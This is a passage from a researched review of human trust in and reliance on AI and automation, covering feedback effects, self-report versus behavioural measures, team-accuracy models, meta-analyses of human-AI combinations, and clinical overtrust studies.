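Downey, Chacko and McElroy addressed the first of these concerns in a 1979 replication, *Attribution of the 'causes' of performance*, which compared new groups with groups of students who had worked together for 12 weeks. In the new groups, they reproduced Staw's effect almost exactly. They expected the established groups to rely on their shared history and pay less attention to the score, but history mattered much less than they predicted. McElroy reports no significant interaction between history and feedback. Twelve weeks is longer than any drone crew spent together, so the score might also influence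 a crew's ratings despite its experience of its pilot.

Research on group cohesion gives some further support. *The Relation Between Group Cohesiveness and Performance*, a meta-analysis, found a small but highly significant link between cohesiveness and performance. The link was stronger in studies that asked members how cohesive their group was than in studies where experimenters tried to make groups more or less cohesive. We would expect this if knowing their group's results inflates members' ratings. But the experimenters' methods may have created only small differences in cohesion, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

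### When trust does not follow the result

Staw's students adjusted their opinions to fit a false score. In other experiments, people ignored the score and responded to something more specific.

In *Impact of Cognitive Load on Human Trust in Hybrid Human-Robot Collaboration*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked 54 people to build a ten-block pyramid with a robotic arm. The arm worked autonomously for some blocks, and the participant controlled it from a keyboard for the others. Each person built the pyramid three times: once looking directly at the blocks, once through cameras, and once through cameras with the picture inverted. Higher blocks earned more points, but participants lost all their points if the pyramid collapsed. The researchers also calculated a "failure risk" from how far off-centre each block was, giving more weight to higher and more recent blocks.

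Changes in trust were not significantly related to points earned in any of the three conditions. Among pyramids that stayed up, trust rose more when the failure risk was lower with the ordinary camera view. It is unclear whether this also held for the direct view, because that result is marked as significant in the regression table, but in a later sentence only the camera result is called significant. The relation was not significant with the inverted picture.

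The scoring rules suggest why people learned so little about the robot from their points. Participants chose how many blocks to put in the base. Under the published rules, a finished pyramid with a base of four is worth 20 points and a single column of ten is worth 55, before subtracting any points forfeited by overriding the robot or running out of time. A high score therefore reflected an ambitious choice more than a skilful robot. A neat stack was better evidence of how well the robot placed blocks, although the participant had placed some of the blocks too.

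Guo and colleagues conclude that trust reduced the risk of failure, arguing that people who trust the robot interfere with it less. But they measured the change in trust with a questionnaire after each task, when participants had already seen how straight the pyramid stood. It's at least as likely that a straight pyramid raised trust.

Trust was also higher after the inverted-picture task than after the easy one, although Guo and colleagues say the robot performed consistently throughout. People took about seven times as long as the robot for each step of the inverted-picture task. They may have trusted the robot more because they had just seen how badly they did the task themselves. If so, trust depends partly on how people compare the machine's ability with their own, and it can change even when the machine's performance doesn't.

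People also have to decide who gets the credit or blame. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people play a student who needs a course schedule from a human adviser. In half of the conditions, the adviser missed that the student had picked an invalid course. Depending on the condition, the adviser then found the mistake in a rule book, asked an AI assistant to check, or received an automatic warning from the assistant. Every student got a valid schedule.

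The adviser's errors lowered people's trust in the adviser on every measure and made them less willing to use the adviser again. Trust in the AI assistant did not change significantly, even though people who saw an error also saw the assistant catch it. In the two-count model, a visible success like this should raise trust. Perhaps people regarded the correction as routine, or focused only on the person they were dealing with. The AI was never wrong, so we can't tell from this experiment whether its mistakes would have lowered trust more than its successes raised it.

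In a second experiment, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) used the same design in a medical setting. They showed 166 people a video of a technician scanning a patient's leg for a blood clot. Each video included either two errors or none, and ended with a satisfactory scan. In the combined data from both experiments, errors lowered all eight ratings of the human expert across the 323 participants. Among the 219 who had seen an AI, errors had no significant effect on trust in the AI or in the expert and AI as a team.

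The contrast between expert and AI is less firmly established than it looks, because Kim and colleagues did not test whether the effect on trust in the human was larger than the effect on trust in the AI. Two effects can differ very little even when only one is statistically significant. Participants also only received the service and did not work alongside the AI. Still, trust in the expert differed even though the final result was correct for everyone. Team performance alone could not have predicted these ratings without information about which member participants had seen make a mistake.

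In the medical study, people rated the technician's expertise at 5.71 out of 7 when an AI monitored the scan automatically, and at 4.61 when the technician worked without AI. Ratings of the course adviser showed no similar difference. So in at least one setting, an AI that performed well may have improved people's opinion of the person working with it.

### Mistaken beliefs about performance

A person can't respond to a failure she never notices. If the navigator in the worked example had mistaken both of her pilot's failures for successes, α would have reached 13 and β would have stayed at 2, so her trust would have ended at 0.87 instead of 0.65. In principle, then, an updating model should use the outcomes a person perceives.

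People can misjudge performance even in work they know well. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools on each one. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Willison (2025) quotes the main finding that tasks took 19% longer with AI. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) notes that the developers thought AI was speeding them up.

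The trial compared beliefs about speed with actual speed and didn't measure trust. But a developer who believes that a tool saves her time has a reason to trust it, and a slowdown she doesn't know about gives her no reason to stop. No single task could have revealed the slowdown, because she did each task only once, either with the tool or without it. A drone crew has a similar problem judging whether its pilot is helping. Even when the crew sees that it missed a target, it can't tell how many targets it would have photographed with a different pilot, or with more or less trust in this one.

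The 19% figure applies to the tools of early 2025, not later ones. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes from newer data that more recent models do materially speed up developers. The size of the speedup is hard to determine because people's opinion of AI had begun to interfere with the measurement. When METR (2026) started a second experiment in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools, many more developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who refused were probably among the people AI helped most, so METR thinks the remaining sample understates the benefit. *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR as calling the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

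TFD (2026), an outside analyst, used data from the second experiment to check whether developers could tell where AI would help. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* estimates a speedup of 6% across the whole sample and 12% on tasks that developers had predicted, before random assignment, would go substantially faster with AI. These estimates, too, are biased because some people refused to take part. But if the difference is real, developers had some sense of which tasks suited AI, even though those in the first trial had misjudged whether it was helping them overall.

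## Whether people who trust a machine rely on it

Trust in a machine can affect a team's performance only by changing what people do, such as whether they accept the machine's output or recheck it. A developer's opinion of an AI tool, for example, can't speed up her work unless it changes how she uses the tool. The claim that trust improves performance therefore needs evidence that trust changes how much people rely on the machine. When researchers compare one person with another, they usually find only a weak link between trust and reliance.

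### From attitude to action

Lee and See describe a chain in which a person's beliefs about a machine lead to trust, trust leads to an intention to rely on the machine, and intention leads to action. Suppose the navigator has watched the pilot hold its course on many legs, so she trusts it and intends to let it fly the next leg unchecked. Then her commander tells her that she will answer personally for any stray into forbidden territory, and she checks every turn, even though she trusts the pilot as much as before.

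Workload can also change reliance without changing trust. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, reports that people usually rely more on automation as tasks get harder, though some studies found the opposite. An overloaded operator may have to use the machine to keep up. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) cites experimental evidence that a task's complexity and uncertainty affect people's reliance on AI but not their trust in it.

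Some people trust a machine but still do the work themselves. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, note that a worker may think an agent is highly accurate but keep a task because it is personally meaningful or high-stakes, or because she wants to be its author. A photographer who enjoys working the camera, for example, might keep doing it by hand. Accountability matters too. One designer in their study said he would not hand over a vague task in a single prompt if he had to present the result to leadership "and be responsible for it".

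Other people rely on a machine they don't trust because they have no alternative. Another designer in the study was the participant least comfortable with delegating to AI, but she didn't know how to do the data analysis herself. "I feel uncomfortable asking AI to do it. But I need to," she said. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) also said they relied heavily on AI but had little trust in it. The paper attributes this to social barriers that keep students from turning to human experts, whom they trust more.

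### Trust compared with self-confidence

A person who can do a job herself has to choose whether to do it or let the machine do it. Lee and Moray (1994) introduced a comparison that researchers still use, between a person's trust in the machine and her confidence in her own ability. They found that operators of a simulated plant tended to choose automatic control when their trust in it exceeded their confidence in their own manual control, and manual control otherwise.

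For example, suppose one navigator rates her trust in the pilot at 7 out of 10 and her confidence in her own flying at 9, while another rates them 5 and 3. Trust minus self-confidence is −2 for the first and +2 for the second. The second navigator will probably rely on the pilot more, even though she trusts it less. If a group contains many people like these two, trust alone will predict reliance badly.

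In three experiments, Patton tested how people's use of automation relates to the difference between their trust in it and their self-confidence. In a simulated warehouse, people used automation more when their trust was higher and their self-confidence lower. Making the task harder did not change how much they used it, but it did not change their self-confidence either. In a task about detecting hostile ships, use differed between the easiest and hardest of four difficulty levels. In the last experiment, with the same task, use depended on how heavy people's workload felt to them and on changes in the difference between trust and self-confidence.

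People's self-confidence may not match their skill. Patton cites a 1995 study by Riley that found no correlation between how accurate people were without automation and how much they used it. She also cites evidence that people are often overconfident, especially at difficult tasks, so some of those who most need a machine's help may not use it.

### How strong the link is

Patton collected 25 published correlations between people's trust ratings and how much they used automation or agreed with it. The correlations averaged 0.15 (0.13 in her discussion) and ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. The highest came from an experiment with six people, so it is weak evidence. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), the published version of her review, also describes the average correlation across people as quite low.

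A correlation of 0.15 means trust accounts for about 2% of the variation in reliance. If trust and reliance are both normally distributed, about 55% of the more trusting half of a group will rely on the machine more than the median person, compared with about 45% of the less trusting half.

The weak correlation between trust and reliance limits how much trust could affect performance through reliance. If reliance correlated at 0.5 with team performance (an invented figure) and trust affected performance only through reliance, trust and performance would correlate at 0.15 × 0.5, or 0.075. A study would need about 1,400 crews to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small, and McNeese and colleagues had 22. If researchers find a much larger correlation, performance may be raising trust, or a common cause may be raising both.

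The average comes from research on automation, and the link may be stronger in human-machine teams. Measurement error also makes correlations look smaller than they are. Still, several newer studies of AI advice also found modest links:

- In an experiment with dermatologists, *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that trust explained 5.8% of the variance in reliance, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.24.
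- In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), trust in an AI's competence was the only kind of trust that predicted reliance. Its standardised effect was 0.21, less than half that of the person's opinion before talking to the AI (0.48).
- *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.43 between trust scores and following an AI's recommendation. However, it also reports negative correlations in each of three separate conditions, which are hard to reconcile with that figure.

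The link between trust and reliance can look much stronger when people rate their trust just before each decision. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports correlations of 0.80 to 0.95 between trust and switching to the AI's answer. But the researchers pooled everyone's decisions, grouped them by trust level, and correlated the group averages, which removes most of the variation between individual decisions. If people switched in 40% of cases at the lowest trust level and 60% at the highest, with a steady rise in between, the group averages would correlate almost perfectly with trust, while the correlation across individual decisions would be only about 0.12.

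There are still reasons to expect a closer link between trust and reliance within one person than between people. Hartzler, a researcher at the defence contractor CAE USA, found that high-trust behaviour was more common when people reported high trust on a real-time measure. *An EEG-network-metric based approach to real-time trust inference in human-autonomy teaming* does not claim that trust ratings are comparable between participants. One person's 7 may be another's 5, which would weaken a correlation across people but not affect a comparison of one person's ratings over time.

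Trust and reliance also rise together when the machine improves, though not equally. Patton and Wickens found that making automation more reliable raised trust ratings twice as fast as dependence. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 participants watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, with one, three or five errors. To measure reliance, they then had participants bid money for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

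Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five, a fall of 6 cents. If participants had taken the tool's record as their own chance of success and bid their expected winnings, they would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents, a fall of 20. Participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so low bids may also reflect doubts about their own ability.

### Professionals working with a coding agent

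In a study from October 2026, Ma and colleagues looked at trust, delegation and the quality of the finished work together. They recruited 20 professionals at a large technology company, five each from data science, design, product management and software engineering. Each had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, using a coding agent with the same AI model for everyone. Participants thought aloud as they worked. The dataset didn't record who had left, as the instructions pointed out, so they had to construct a substitute for it.

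Before the task, participants answered two questions about trusting AI and two about how comfortable they were delegating to it. Afterwards, two researchers with data-science expertise graded each participant's work for completeness and validity, checking scores that an AI model had suggested.

Participants who trusted AI more were more confident in their output (a rank correlation of 0.68), more engaged (0.62) and more satisfied with using AI (0.53). Their work was not significantly more complete or valid. Of the 15 participants who trained a model, 11 submitted one with a basic flaw. The information the model was meant to predict was missing, and had been made up from the same data the model then used to predict it. The model's high accuracy was therefore meaningless, and none of the 11 noticed.

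Participants reported their trust before the task, so success at it can't have caused that trust. But the study is exploratory, and Ma and colleagues describe its findings as hypothesis-generating. With only 20 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link between trust and quality. Expertise may also have hidden a link, because people with more data-science expertise trusted AI more (a correlation of 0.51) but tended to finish less of the task. If trust helped people finish, the experts' slower way of working could have offset that benefit.

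The study also compared what people said about delegation with what they did. Participants rated how involved they usually are when working with AI, on a five-point scale from leaving everything to the AI to full human involvement. Two researchers then rated each session on the same scale. The participants' ratings were only weakly related to the researchers' ratings. On average, the 12 novices overestimated their involvement by about one point, while the eight experts were close to accurate. One designer rated his usual way of working as human-led, but sent the agent only two prompts. In the first, he pasted in the task description and asked for a plan, and in the second, he asked whether the result met the requirements.

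This mismatch may arise partly because the question asked about participants' usual work, while the task was new to them. One expert who trusted AI said he would start more manually with an unfamiliar dataset. Participants' behavior was more closely related to the results than their answers were. Those who stayed more involved completed less of the task (−0.59) but understood their work better (0.73).

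### Delegation in a quiz tournament

People also decide case by case whether to rely on a machine, which a single trust rating can't capture. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, May 2026) reports on two quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams and chose AI teammates from a pool of 16 agents. Over 24 matches, the researchers recorded 387 decisions about delegating to an agent and 1,440 about adopting its answers.

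Teams made the delegation decisions in a round where any player, human or AI, could buzz in to answer. A wrong answer could lose points and bar the whole team from answering that question. Teams could mute an agent to stop it from buzzing, but they had to decide before they knew what it would answer. In the other round, the humans first agreed on their own answer. They then saw answers from two agents, with explanations and confidence scores, and gave a final answer.

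An agent's recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether a team muted it. Teams also muted agents more on topics where agents did badly, such as music. A muted agent still offered answers in the other round, so a team could take its advice without letting it act alone. A single measure of the team's trust in the agent would not separate these two kinds of reliance.

When teams had no answer of their own or weren't confident in it, they adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time, which fits the idea that people weigh their trust in a machine against their confidence in themselves. An observer also coded the reasons teams gave when they revised an answer. Teams cited agreement with the AI for 54.8% of these decisions, their own knowledge for 35.0%, and an agent's reputation for only 2.0%. Players may have had opinions about an agent that they didn't voice, but most of the reasons they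 gave concerned the question itself.

Teams rarely misjudged when to rely on the agents. They failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped, and replaced a correct answer with a wrong AI one in 1.7% of the cases where they had been right. Gor and colleagues discuss these choices as trust, but they recorded reliance. A team might leave an accurate agent unmuted simply because it was winning points.

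### Approving and interrupting a coding agent

Records of everyday use cover far more people than experiments do, but they are hard to interpret as evidence of trust. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure exceeded 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

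Experienced users automatically approve the agent's actions more often than new users do, which suggests they trust it more, but they also interrupt it more often, which suggests the opposite. Anthropic suggests that new users have little reason to interrupt because they check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Automatic approval may also rise partly because people who dislike the agent are less likely to reach 750 sessions.

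The way software asks for approval also affects how well approvals reflect trust. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests to carry out a single action but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. Anthropic suspects that many users approve single actions by reflex. In August 2026, it began making automatic approval the default for new sessions on several of its plans, with an automated check to block risky actions. Since then, a user who never approves anything by hand may simply have kept the default. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that conversation records show what users say next but leave their beliefs largely unobserved.

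### Questionnaires and behaviour

Most researchers still measure trust by asking people about it. Of the 33 studies in the review *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, 24 used self-report alone, seven combined it with another method, and two used behaviour alone.

| Measure | What it records | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | A person's stated attitude | People may misremember, and they use rating scales differently |
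| Accepting advice | Agreement with the machine | The person might have made the same choice anyway |
| Time under automatic control | Use of the machine | Workload and default settings affect it |
| Bidding to use the machine | How much its help seems to be worth | Doubts about one's own ability affect it |
| Watching the machine | Attention to what it does | A busy person may have no time to look |

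Questionnaires can measure trust reasonably well even if they predict behaviour badly. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes how McGrath and colleagues tested a 12-item trust scale and a three-item version. Scores on both changed when the researchers changed how trustworthy a system was, and the short version predicted people's intention to rely on the system, though people may not act on that intention.

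*Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* tested self-report measures in human-machine teams, though most such scales were not written for these teams. Anyone using its results should also check the *Corrigendum* (2025) in the same proceedings.

Patton suggests that how much people watch a machine may be the best behavioural indicator of their trust in it. People who trusted automation more looked at it less, with an average correlation of −0.31. But that average comes from only three correlations, two from the same study of 35 people and the third from a study of six.

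To tell whether people relied on a machine's advice, researchers need to know what those people would have done without it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that agreement alone doesn't show reliance, because a person and an AI may have reached the same answer independently. Gor and colleagues avoided this problem by recording each team's answer before showing the team the agents' answers.

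### When researchers call reliance "trust"

Some researchers treat reliance as trust. *How Can I Trust You?* notes that reliance is sometimes called "trust behavior". In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more*, Gall and Stanton (2024) had 31 people guide aircraft to safety with an artificial teammate. They counted accepting its recommendations as trust, and rejecting or ignoring them as no trust. "Trusted more" in their title therefore means that people accepted those agents' recommendations more often.

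Using "trust" to mean reliance makes the claim that trust improves performance partly true by definition. Suppose a person scores 60 points when flying by hand and the autopilot scores 80. The expected score is 70 if the autopilot flies half the mission and 80 if it flies all of it. If "trust" means the share of the mission the autopilot flies, then trust raises performance, however the person feels about the autopilot. If the autopilot scored 40, trust defined this way would lower performance, so the effect shows only whether the autopilot flies better than the person.

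In a US Army study, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 military aviators handled four tasks at once in a simulator, in four trials of about five minutes each. They could turn on automation for any task, either on their own initiative or when the system prompted them. They filled in one trust questionnaire before the trials and another after each trial.

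Neither questionnaire predicted how long the aviators used automation, whether they turned it on themselves, or whether they followed prompts. The task mattered much more. They turned automation on unprompted in 59 of 68 cases for managing resources and 51 for tracking a target, but only 25 for communications and 24 for monitoring the system. They were also more likely to follow a prompt when their workload was higher. Spending 10 percentage points more of the time under automation went with a score about 1.06 points higher, so a researcher who called that time "trust" would conclude that trust goes with better performance, despite the questionnaire results.

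The study had only 17 aviators, too few to rule out a moderate link between trust and reliance. But it provides no evidence that a more trusting attitude raised anyone's score by increasing their use of automation.

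## When relying on the machine helps and when it harms

Whether more reliance improves the results depends on which of the two does the job better, the person or the machine. The simplest case is a decision that either could make alone, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture. Let h be a radiologist's accuracy when she works alone, m the machine's accuracy, and r the share of cases in which she accepts its answer. If her choice to accept has nothing to do with which of them is right, together they will get this share of cases right:

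team accuracy = rm + (1 − r)h

The term rm covers the cases where she accepts the machine's answer, and (1 − r)h covers those where she uses her own. Adding 0.1 to r changes team accuracy by 0.1 × (m − h), so more reliance helps only if m is greater than h. Suppose the radiologist is right 70% of the time and doubles her reliance from 0.4 to 0.8:

| Machine's accuracy | Team accuracy at r = 0.4 | Team accuracy at r = 0.8 |
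|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

If a rise in trust made her rely on the machine more, that rise would add six points with the better machine and cost four with the worse one. So high trust can't always go with high performance, at least where trust affects reliance at all. (Since that effect is usually weak, the real changes would probably be smaller.)

Under this formula, the team's accuracy always lies between the person's and the machine's, so the best policy is to always rely on the more accurate of the two. If a machine is 85% accurate, a radiologist who always accepts its answer will be right 85% of the time. If she accepts it in exactly 85% of cases, her accuracy falls to 83%, even though her reliance may seem well calibrated.

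The formula doesn't cover work that only the machine can do, such as flying the aircraft in the drone crew. But the navigator can still choose between accepting the machine pilot's report of the aircraft's heading and checking it herself.

### Telling good advice from bad

People don't usually accept advice at random. The radiologist may notice that the machine has mistaken a shadow for a fracture. Let a be the probability that she relies on the machine when it is right, and b the probability that she relies on it when it is wrong. Then:

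team accuracy = m[a + (1 − a)h] + (1 − m)(1 − b)h

When the machine is right, she can get the correct answer either by relying on it or by rejecting its answer and working the case out herself. When the machine is wrong, she has to reject its answer and work the case out correctly herself. If a and b are equal, she isn't telling good advice from bad, and the formula reduces to the simpler one.

Suppose she relies on the machine for 90% of the questions it gets right and 30% of those it gets wrong. Her accuracy is then 90% with the 85% accurate machine and 78% with the 60% accurate one. Both figures are higher than she or the machine would achieve alone, even though relying on the 60% accurate machine indiscriminately would make her less accurate.

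More trust probably raises both a and b. Each point added to a raises the team's performance by m(1 − h), and each point added to b lowers it by (1 − m)h. With the better machine, more trust helps unless it raises b by more than about 2.4 times as much as a. With the worse machine, more trust can still help, but only if it raises a by at least 1.6 times as much as b.

A team's overall rate of reliance is a poor measure of its accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. They can get everything right if they override it only when it is wrong, but they score 33.3% if they override it only when it is right. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore separates how often people follow an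 AI from how well they judge each recommendation.

### How often combinations beat their best member

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that compared people working with AI, people alone and AI alone. They measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). The second comparison slightly understates how well people did with AI, because choosing the higher of two measured scores tends to favor scores raised by chance.

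That average conceals two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
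|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If people followed the AI in a random 78% of cases, they would reach the 69% for hotel reviews. Following it at random could not produce the 90% for birds at any rate, so people must have told good advice from bad, or looked again at the picture when the AI disagreed with them. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, the people who could gain the most from a good machine are also the least able to judge when to follow its advice.

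In the quiz tournaments, however, Gor and colleagues found that a team's skill at answering questions did not predict its skill at using AI. Teams of middling skill best balanced accepting and rejecting the AI's advice, while some strong teams rejected too much good advice and some weak teams accepted too much bad advice.

The experiments in the 2024 analysis mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the results. From 1,955 comparisons in 420 papers, they again found that people did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the comparisons included the AI working alone, and in those, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though the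 studies also differed in other ways that could explain this.

Part of the problem may be that experiments give people little chance to learn when the AI is wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 result. Combined performance was somewhat better in studies where participants found out how their decisions had turned out. Explanations from the AI were associated with performance gains when participants received this feedback and losses when they didn't. Because the reanalysis compares different studies, an experiment that gave feedback to only some participants would provide stronger evidence.

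### When the person and the machine share information

The formula for selective reliance assumes that the radiologist's own judgment is equally accurate whether the machine is right or wrong. But the same cases are often hard for both people and machines. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives counts from a study in which 21 endoscopists diagnosed bowel lesions. The doctors' first judgments were right in 86% of the cases the AI got right but only 52% of those it got wrong. If the radiologist's own accuracy also fell to 0.30 whenever the 85% accurate machine was wrong, but stayed at 0.70 overall, her accuracy with the machine would be 0.86 instead of 0.90.

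Shared information can also lead people to count the same evidence twice. Suppose a shadow on an X-ray counts one point towards a fracture, and the patient's easy movement counts 1.5 points against. The radiologist's total is −0.5, so she rules out a fracture. Using only the shadow, the AI reports one point towards a fracture. If she adds this to her total, she gets +0.5 and changes her mind, although she has learned nothing new. If she gave the AI's report 0.4 of its full weight, her total would be −0.1 and she would keep her first answer.

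Economists call this mistake correlation neglect, and a group based mainly at MIT has built a theory of AI assistance around it. The group's *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the benefit of an AI's advice as the value of its new information minus a penalty for using that information badly. Its *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, November 2026) adds trust to the model.

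In this model, overlap is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has, and trust is the weight she gives to the AI's evidence, with 1 as full weight. If she ignores the overlap completely, advice makes her less accurate when both of these conditions hold:

- The overlap is greater than 1 − trust/2.
- The AI's capability is less than (trust + 2 × overlap − 2)/trust times her own, where capability measures how informative each one's evidence is.

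At full trust and 90% overlap, the AI's advice is harmful if its capability is below 80% of the human's. At half trust the threshold falls to 60%, so undertrust protects the human from some weak AIs. But undertrust also wastes good advice, so the AI alone starts to outperform the human and AI together at a lower level of AI capability.

This harm is small in the model. If a person is right 70% of the time and gives the AI full weight, the published equations imply that double counting lowers her accuracy by at most about one percentage point. MIT's announcement, WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (2026), describes teams that do worse than either member alone. That can't happen under the paper's main theorem, because the combination always does at least as well as the weaker member.

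Kong and colleagues applied the model to ChatBench, an experiment in which crowdworkers answered multiple-choice questions alone and again after seeing an AI's answer. The AI was either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, both from 2024. Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4% with AI, although people gave the AI's evidence only about 0.285 of the ideal weight. At that level of trust, advice does harm only if the overlap exceeds 86%. Kong and colleagues estimated the overlap at 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, and the data ruled out complete correlation neglect. So people in this experiment trusted AI too little, and the danger of double counting remains largely theoretical.

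Kong and colleagues also simulated calibrated trust, using a rule that chose whichever answer, the person's or the AI's, was more likely to be right. With GPT-4o, the rule raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%, still below the 88.4% that GPT-4o scored alone. With Llama, the rule did 1.4 points worse than the real people. They attribute this to people being able to read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning, while the rule used only two numbers.

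People can make a similar mistake when several machines agree. In the quiz tournaments, teams abandoned a right answer more than 10% of the time when both AIs gave the same wrong one, compared with 1.7% overall. Agreement between two AIs is strong evidence only if they don't tend to make the same mistakes.

### Overtrust in practice

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide each participant, then staged an emergency with artificial smoke and fire alarms. All 26 participants followed the robot during the emergency, though half had seen it navigate badly minutes before. According to the World Economic Forum's *Would you trust a robot to save your life?* (2016), participants questioned its directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself. Even then, some followed it towards a dark room blocked by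 furniture.

In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that made mistakes. The smoke and alarms may have made people more trusting, or they may have followed the robot because they had no better idea. They may also have assumed that the researchers would keep them safe. Because everyone followed the robot, the result can't show whether people who trusted it more were more likely to follow.

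*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, so the radiologists had good reason to trust it. But 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Among inexperienced readers, accuracy was 79.7% with correct suggestions and 19.8% with wrong ones. Among very experienced readers, it was 82.3% and 45.5%. These figures don't carry over directly to clinics, because a machine that is wrong in 30% of cases is easier to overtrust than one that rarely fails.

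*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) reports a similar pattern among 223 health professionals. Correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely, and wrong advice pushed accuracy below what they managed without help. (The tenfold figure probably refers to odds, since a probability above 10% can't rise tenfold.)

Campagner and colleagues compiled data from seven clinical studies in which clinicians recorded a judgment, saw the AI's advice, and then made a final decision. Their counts show how often clinicians kept a right answer when the AI was wrong, and how often they gave up a wrong answer when it was right:

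| Study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Kept right answer against wrong advice | Took right advice after wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 91% | 16% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 86% | 41% |
| Bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 85% | 37% |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 85% | 34% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 90% | 81% |
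| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 78% | 34% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 64% | 77% |

Overtrust was clearest in the study of colorectal lesions. When the AI was wrong, endoscopists changed 540 of their 1,494 correct judgments to wrong ones. But when it was right, they corrected 827 of their 1,078 wrong judgments, so they were still more accurate with the AI than they or the AI had been alone.

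In the first four studies, the clinicians with AI did worse than the AI alone, apparently mainly because they trusted it too little. They usually stood by their right answers, but when they were wrong, they rejected the AI's correct advice most of the time. Campagner and colleagues instead attribute the result to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but too little trust is a simpler explanation that fits their own counts.

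Clinicians followed good advice far more often in the two studies that used real AI tools (for spinal X-rays and colorectal lesions) than in the five that used simulated ones. Two studies are too few to show that real tools are more persuasive, but experiments with simulated advice may underestimate how readily clinicians follow AI.

People can also fail to benefit from good advice when it comes from newer AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning on written cases, although GPT-4 performed well by itself.

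Published rates of overreliance are hard to compare because researchers divide by different totals. The 540 spoiled judgments are 36% of the cases where the endoscopist was right and the AI wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* divides by all initial disagreements, which would make the rate 21%. Gor and colleagues divide by every case their quiz teams first got right, and the same method gives 7% for the endoscopists.

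### The table-clearing robot

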